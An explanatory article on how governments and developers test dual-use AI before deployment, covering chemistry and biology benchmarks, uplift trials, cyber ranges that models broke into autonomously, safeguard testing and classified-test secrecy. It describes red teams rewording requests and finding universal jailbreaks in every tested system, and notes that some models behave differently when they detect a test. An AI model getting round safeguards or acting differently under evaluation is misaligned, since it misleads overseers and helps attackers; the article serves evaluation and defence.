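# Pre-deployment testing of dual-use AI, and how to test defence and intelligence systems safely

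## What is dual-use AI, and what does testing it before deployment mean?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can be used for both civilian and military purposes, or for both protective and harmful ones. Governments test commercial products to find out what they would let a hostile state or a terrorist do, and they test the AI that their own soldiers and intelligence analysts will rely on to find out whether it works. Either kind of test is a pre-deployment test if it takes place before a company releases the model or a government puts the system into service.

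An AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. Much of the testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. But software that does only one thing, such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs, can also be dual-use.

### One ability, two uses

Cybersecurity provides a simple example. Suppose a model can read a program's code and find mistakes that would let an intruder in. The program's owner and an intruder would both use the model to find those mistakes, and would differ only in whether they then fix or exploit them.

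In chemistry, too, one procedure can serve either purpose. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives how to synthesise a protein as an example of the kind of question involved, since the same process could yield a good material or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's research lead was more surprised that models which recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. They also did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The right refusal rate is hard to determine, since many people who ask how to make a protein are presumably students and chemists.

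The best-known case in image analysis is Maven, a US Defense Department project that began in 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in pictures and video, which helps military commands locate things and points analysts to unusual activity. Similar software can pick out stranded cars in pictures of a flooded town.

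The term "dual use" predates these AI systems and has a settled meaning in export control. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries founded in 1996, covers conventional weapons and "sensitive dual-use goods and technologies", meaning civilian products that could also strengthen a foreign military. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists 42 participating states. The members agree on lists of such items, and each applies controls under its own laws and at its own discretion. An archived US Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes a separate sensitive list for listed items that are "militarily critical".

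The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens frontier models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. This seems right as a description of the policy problem, because civilian trade in these things is valuable and some of the buyers are dangerous. The comparison works less well for deciding which items to control. An export official can look up a laser's specifications, but someone has to test a new model to find out what it can do. Although its developer knows how much data and computing power went into it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, warns that such figures have an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities.

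That draft therefore defines its subject largely by performance. It takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, broadly trained model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added protections meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

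### Testing a commercial model for misuse

Testers who check for misuse ask how much harm an attacker could do with a model that a company plans to sell or give away, and how much of that harm would be new. An attacker may already have other tools that work better, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance applies only to the risk that a model adds.

Developers run such tests on their own models, and government bodies also run them, mostly by voluntary agreement with the developers. In the United States the main civilian body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center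 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Older documents call it the AI Safety Institute (until June 2025) or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (until autumn 2026). The latest name reflects a presidential order of September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies, so "SI" in a recent American document means AI.

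CAISSI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects national security networks, also has a key role in the American government's voluntary testing programme, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

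Several terms describe the testing these bodies do. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. A benchmark, such as DualChem, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they easily become unreliable. If the questions reach a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. This problem is called contamination, and Scale has withheld DualChem's data to avoid it. In red teaming, people act as an adversary would, for example by rewording a harmful request until the model complies.

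Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Governments usually want to know a model's uplift, but a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute argues that, for many tasks, testers can get a directly meaningful answer only by measuring how people and the model perform together. In one such study, people use a model to propose and troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

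These methods are young. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The agency's guidance on measuring uplift was at an earlier stage. NIST released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in late November 2026, with comments due in February 2027.

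Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Developers often give CAISSI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have answered. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. While a developer keeps the weights on its own computers, it can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do very little to take them back, so testing after publication is too late to change much.

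In a test for misuse, a high score is a bad result. The model fails if it can give substantial help with something dangerous and its safeguards do not reliably keep that help from people who would abuse it. Even a clear failure does not mean an attack will happen, because an attack may also require equipment, materials and a means of distribution that no model supplies. A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

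After a bad test result, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, keep the weights private, or delay the release. It can also release the model first to a small group, such as security professionals who will use it to repair software before attackers get the model. In the United States, the choice has mostly stayed with the company. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can volunteer to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, but they need no licence. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

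### Testing a system for service

Testing for service checks whether a state's own people can depend on a system, such as target-recognition software for a drone or a tool that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence analyst. Here the government is the customer, so it can write requirements into the contract, demand the developer's data and refuse to field the system.

Military test offices do most of this testing for the armed forces. An operational test is a trial of a military system by its real users under realistic conditions. In the United States, operational test agencies run these trials, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the director's office as the independent authority on whether new weapons work as intended.

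The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to judge a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality. Roughly, they check whether the system does its job, whether ordinary troops can operate and maintain it, whether it holds up under attack and whether it does the damage it is meant to do. Attacks include those specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data a system learns from. Testers must also find out how well operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice when it starts to behave oddly. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s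 ambitions* (2026) that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations.

A system fails these tests because of a weakness in how it performs or how people use it. It might recognise tanks in its training pictures but miss them in fog, or it might work well but have operators who trust it in the wrong situations. The developer may then have to retrain it until it meets the requirements, or commanders may limit the conditions in which troops can use it. Testing continues after the system is fielded because its performance can drift as the world changes, and the manual provides for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear.

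A result from one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on the other. A model that could reliably break into well-defended networks would worry CAISSI but appeal to a military cyber unit. A model too weak to help an attacker would pass a test for misuse, but that weakness might make it useless in service. A capability evaluation looks for the model's best performance, because an adversary can try many times and needs only one success. A soldier, however, needs to know how the system will perform in ordinary and bad conditions.

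Some models now need both kinds of test. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day American strike campaign. Claude is a commercial product that companies and private individuals also use. The article argues that the Pentagon's habit of testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely suited older, narrow software that stayed fixed, but does not suit general-purpose models that change constantly. Pentagon strategy nonetheless calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) until test procedures for it mature, so it gives testers little help with these models.

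### Why secrets make testing difficult

Government secrecy complicates both kinds of test. Information is classified when a government formally marks it as secret because its disclosure could damage national security. A security clearance is an official decision, usually made after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The person must normally also need the information for their work. Many of the engineers who best understand a frontier model have no clearance, and many officials who know the relevant secrets lack experience building models.

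The central difficulty is that a realistic test needs secret information, and running the test puts that information at risk. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to know which steps most people fail at and what a correct answer looks like, and governments guard that knowledge closely. If testers type their questions into the developer's computers, the developer may learn what the government worries about, and so may anyone who has broken into those computers. If the developer instead hands over the weights, it risks losing its most valuable property, and the government has to protect something foreign spies would like to steal. Testing a targeting system also puts secrets at risk, because the most useful scenarios resemble real war plans and an honest report lists the conditions under which the system fails. Testers can reduce the danger by using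 a proxy question, which is not secret and is chosen because skill at it should track skill at the secret question. They then have to show that it does, which is difficult without using the secret question.

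## What does a pre-deployment test of a dual-use model consist of?

A full evaluation of a dual-use model begins with a description of the attacker and ends with a report to the developer. The stages in between come in roughly the same order whether or not the questions are secret, though few evaluations include all of them. Testers can run hundreds of knowledge questions automatically, but a laboratory trial needs volunteers, equipment and weeks of time, so they often have to judge a model only from the stages that are easier to run.

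### Threat model and access

Testers first write a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, what they want to do, and what skills and resources they already have. An answer that is useless to an expert may help a student, so a test score means little until testers have defined the attacker.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led test of whether an unreleased model would help someone plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The fictional attacker had a little scientific education. In chemistry, the volunteers who played this role had to have passed at least one college course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear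 scenario concerned a smuggler with $75,000.

The choice of attacker limits what the result covers. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with either no relevant education or a lot of it, so their findings don't show how much the model would help a trained chemist.

The testers then need a copy of the model or access to it, often in a version without safeguards. In late 2026, for example, UK AISI tested whether OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled could break into a network. Such tests show what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. Ordinary customers may get much less help from the model, so testers examine the safeguards separately.

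Testers also have to record which version of a model they tested, because developers often keep training it after the first test. UK AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on AISI's simulated networks than the version it had tested shortly before. It warned that such changes can meaningfully alter estimates of what frontier models can do, even when no new model has been released.

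### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean finding the set-up that gets the best performance out of a model.

Test results depend heavily on how long the model may work, which testers usually limit in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that testing bodies from several countries ran two models on public hacking benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes. One model tended to give up early, and the other kept going without making much use of the extra tokens.

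Newer models can use far more tokens. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a long simulated attack in April 2026, its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Testers can therefore miss much of a new model's ability if they use a limit that was ample for the previous generation. The joint exercise's organisers advise testers to try several limits on a comparable model before the main test.

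Faults in the test can also make a model look weaker than it is. In the joint exercise, the two models ran into software bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The measured success rates may therefore have been too low, although the models could still have solved these tasks another way, and UK AISI thinks more capable models probably would have. Testers can catch such problems by reading the records of failed attempts.

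Grading also introduces errors, especially when testers use one model to grade another. Another part of the joint exercise tested how well models avoided helping with fraud or leaking sensitive information. One AI grader disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time, and a second about 28%. In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient. UK AISI concluded that AI graders could not yet reliably replace people for this work.

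### Knowledge questions

The simplest tests measure a model's knowledge. If the questions are multiple-choice, testers have to allow for guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for several models on WMDP-Chem, a public set of chemistry questions with four options each, where blind guessing would score 25%. If a model guesses blindly whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 58.6% means that it can answer about 45% of the questions, and 78.2% means about 71%.

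Scale AI's DualChem contains 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Their purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier tests were built around openly harmful requests. According to FedScoop, experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The US government chose chemistry as the subject.

The best model on DualChem was 67% accurate, but it is hard to say how much a novice could do with such a model. About a third of its answers would be wrong, and the novice might not know which ones. An expert could discard the wrong answers and use the rest, so the same model could give an expert more uplift than a novice.

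Knowledge tests also go out of date. Once every new model answers a question correctly, that question can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated each question's difficulty statistically from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An average over the whole benchmark would understate that improvement.

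### Multi-step tasks with tools

An attack involves many decisions, and a mistake in one step can ruin the next. A whole attack is easiest to test in cybersecurity, because a simulated network can behave much like a real one and nobody gets hurt.

Testers often start with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved its expert-level challenges 73% of the time, although no model could complete any of them before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026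 and got through 22 steps on average.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrower set of cyber tests, so those tests could measure little further progress.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced that two models had solved it.

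Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the builders of earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Without hints, they had to obtain an administrator's scrambled password, which would give them control of the research section.

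Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network had no security staff to notice an intruder, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the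 result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. These shortcomings matter less when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range, so the evidence of rapid improvement is strong.

UK AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker. An autonomous test like this one is only partial evidence of that, because a skilled person might correct the model's mistakes, while an unskilled one might hinder it.

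### Trials with human participants

To measure uplift directly, researchers divide volunteers at random into a group that can use the model and a group that can't, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025 the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and to frontier models without safety filters, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks the volunteers worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out how to do each task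 themselves, and the people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures before getting stuck. One of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, that the lack of an effect on overall success surprised many experts.

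The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.24 to 2.6. The result is compatible with AI making novices much less likely to finish, or more than twice as likely.

Researchers also disagree about why the AI group did so poorly. Some pointed to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the lab and struggle to put into words. If that is the main obstacle, better models may not help novices much. Others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough.

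Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for an answer in the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task in which people had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

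This reanalysis weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier but doesn't settle it, because the people who chose badly may also have been worse with their hands and might have failed even with better choices. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

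Trials on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that UK AISI found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The difference from the laboratory trial is not surprising, because answering a question or writing a plan leaves out much of the work on which Hong's volunteers got stuck.

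Gupta and colleagues also studied planning, with 527 participants in the four weapons fields. One group planned an attack with internet search and revised the plan the next day with the model, another used only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

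The study's results show why testers need to measure the quality of a model's answers separately from uplift. A model may give excellent instructions that add little to what a determined person can already find online. In chemistry, experts judged the model's instructions to be at least as good as an expert teacher's in 69% of the plans they rated, but the model did not improve the chemical plans enough to count as material uplift under the study's rule. It met that threshold only in the radiological field.

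### Tests of the safeguards

After testing what a model can do without safeguards, testers find out how hard it is to get the same help from a version with safeguards. A common method is to send it a large set of harmful requests and count the refusals. *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, provides 1,010 such requests, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. Of the requests, 500 are public and the rest are private.

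A count of refusals can be misleading, because a model that refuses every question about biology would get a perfect score but be useless to biologists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups prompts into sets of three with the same framing, of which one is benign, one is borderline and one is dual-use. Testers can then see whether a model refuses more often as the risk rises. The benchmark contains 47 of these sets, plus 15 prompts that any model should refuse.

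DualChem found a similar problem. The models answered most of the questions they recognised as dual-use, and their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts'. To fix this, developers have to make models better at telling which requests are dangerous, not just more likely to refuse.

Fixed lists of requests also don't show how a model holds up against attackers who adapt. Red teams therefore search for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers still found one in every system they tested.

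A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to bypass may deter a casual user, but it would not stop a state, and it gives little protection once someone publishes the method. Novices may not need a method for bypassing safeguards. In the study by Zhang, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards.

### Thresholds and the report to the developer

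The testers next compare their results with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will take further precautions. They should set the rule for this comparison before they see the data, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to dismiss a worrying result.

Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if the difference between the groups was statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons and covered at least a tenth of the scale on which experts graded the plans. Both conditions had to hold for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they revised with it. A strict rule like this protects against false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, particularly with only about 45 people in each group. In chemistry, for instance, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but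 this did not meet all the conditions.

The baseline matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with internet search. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release would add. But the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model, so each release in a long series could add an immaterial amount while the total help available to an attacker grows a great deal.

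Some thresholds concern what the model can do by itself. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that the UK government's test by AISI, using Zero Energy, supports OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet its "critical" cybersecurity threshold.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, ideally while there is still time to fix what they found. A useful report gives the model version, the state of its safeguards, the tools and token limit, and the number of attempts. After its radiological result, the Amazon team trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help that had caused concern, and updated its content filters. In a second round of testing, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, though the team used the same framework for both rounds. To check whether the fix was general, a tester would also try scenarios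 the developer had not seen.

### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions testers could have asked, and the same model would score somewhat differently on a different selection. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the best model on DualChem, this is 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/600), or about 0.038, so the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is probably within about 4 percentage points of 67%.

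A score of 67% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Testers need four times as many questions to halve the margin.

A different calculation applies when a model never succeeds. Suppose it fails a task 50 times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.058, so a success rate of up to about 6% is still compatible with the result. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximation of this upper limit. The table gives both figures for tests of different sizes.

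| Questions or attempts | Margin around a score of 67% | Highest success rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±13 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±5 points | 1% |
| 600 | ±4 points | 0.5% |

A model with a 6% success rate has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. It could therefore fail every test and still be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

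Perfect scores from a small number of attempts also leave uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. More importantly, all 12 attempts were on a single network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can reliably break into that network, but UK AISI would need to test it on more networks to learn much about its chances elsewhere.

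Small numbers of attempts also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. Mythos Preview improved from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten, but if the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least that big about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved a second range in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before.

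These calculations are especially important for secret tests. A government may have only a few dozen questions about a classified subject, because few people have both the clearance and the knowledge to write them. In the nuclear field, cleared experts inside the government do this work. With 50 questions, testers could identify a model that answers almost everything or almost nothing correctly, but they would have trouble detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% in one model to 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, they would need nearly 400 questions per model if each model received its own set. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, but usually not to as few as 50.

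Asking the same 50 questions repeatedly shows how consistently a model answers them, but does little to reduce the uncertainty about how it would answer other questions. The margin of error is wider if several questions depend on the same fact, because a model will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

### Other reasons a score can mislead

The margin of error covers only the random variation from which questions were sampled. A test with thousands of questions can still give the wrong result if the model has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such contamination in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites evidence that contamination inflates scores, and inflates them more in larger models.

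In a test for misuse, contamination tends to cause a false alarm, because the model looks more knowledgeable than it is. It can also make a benchmark useless for tracking progress, since a later model may score higher only because it had more chances to memorise the answers. Testers can check for contamination by comparing scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. But the private questions must stay private, which is hard when the model runs on the developer's servers. Double-blind evaluation is one proposed solution.

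Too little elicitation, by contrast, makes a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI therefore described its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Human trials have this weakness too. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, and 40% of the AI group in Hong's trial never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have got much more out of the same models. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score may not reflect what they would do in real use.

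Even an accurate test score does not show how much harm a model could help someone do. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But in Hong's trial, only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, although those scores suggest that a model could give a novice better help than most laboratories could. The trial also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Its models were older than the best ones that took the virology test, which explains some of the difference between the test scores and the trial results, but probably not all of it.

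In cybersecurity the gap may be narrower, because an attacker can let the model do the work itself. Zero Energy had no security staff, but Haigh noted that its network may be more secure than many real organisations' networks.

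## What can a sensitive test reveal, and to whom?

A test can expose the questions, the model weights, the results, the evaluator's interests and, in a field trial, how the system behaves. The other party to the test may learn these things, and so may a foreign intelligence service that watches the trial or breaks into either party's computers.

### Questions, answer keys and methods

A weapons expert's question can be secret even without its answer. If it asks how to prevent one particular fault, a reader learns that the fault is a serious obstacle. The answer key is more dangerous because it also contains the solution. Testers can keep the key to themselves and grade the answers privately, but once the model answers correctly, the solution is also on whatever computer stores its output. Follow-up questions give hints too, since a tester who moves on to the next step has presumably accepted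 the last answer.

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), a paper on outside evaluations of company-owned AI, gives two reasons for keeping test questions private. Some questions could harm national security if they leaked, and leaked questions can contaminate training data. The second reason applies even to harmless questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one because OpenAI's computers would have received the puzzles.

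Testers may also want to hide how they run and score a test. The paper draws a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, then changed how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer might not even need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

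### The weights and the company's other secrets

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights can get many of the model's abilities without that expense. As ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains, the thief can also run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version.

How easily a thief could use a stolen model for harm depends on the version. Filters and account checks run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the stolen file. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so the thief would have to undo it with more training. If the thief stole a version made for testers that never had this training, they could use it for harm immediately.

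In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers with advanced techniques.

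This matters for the government's secrets too. RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its model weights and doesn't cover its records of what customers ask. But a company is unlikely to guard a tester's questions better than its weights, which are its most valuable property.

Developers have other secrets that a test may expose. They rarely publish a model's architecture (its internal structure) or the details of its training, because competitors could copy them. They may also want to hide exactly how their safeguards work, since knowing this would help people get around them. Some of this information can leak through the model's output. Evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make test scores more precise, but an outsider can use them to work out parts of the architecture. Companies that join the American voluntary testing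 programme may also face direct questions, which the Congressional Research Service expects to cover architecture, training data and the results of red teaming.

### The results

A test report that names the steps of an attack where the model helped most shows an attacker what to ask it. The report is less useful to an attacker if the developer fixes the problem before publication, as the Amazon team did after its radiological result.

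Sometimes even the existence of a result is sensitive. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Rivals still learned from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that current models can find them, which could encourage them to look. The companies also warned everyone else to replace the affected cryptography, which few organisations would hurry to do without knowing why.

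Test results can also reveal what a state is able to do. Under Executive Order 14409, American agencies are developing a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying it keeps adversaries from working out which attacks on software the government can and cannot detect. The companies will presumably learn how their own models score, but she points out that developers without a security clearance may not learn the results, and many of the professionals who defend power companies and other critical infrastructure will not. An attacker can find out some of what a released model can do by trying it, so this secrecy may sometimes hinder defenders more than attackers.

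### Queries and field trials

The questions an intelligence service asks can reveal its interests even if no single question is secret. If 30 of the 50 questions in a test concern one model of radar, the supplier could reasonably guess that the service expects to face that radar or has trouble identifying it.

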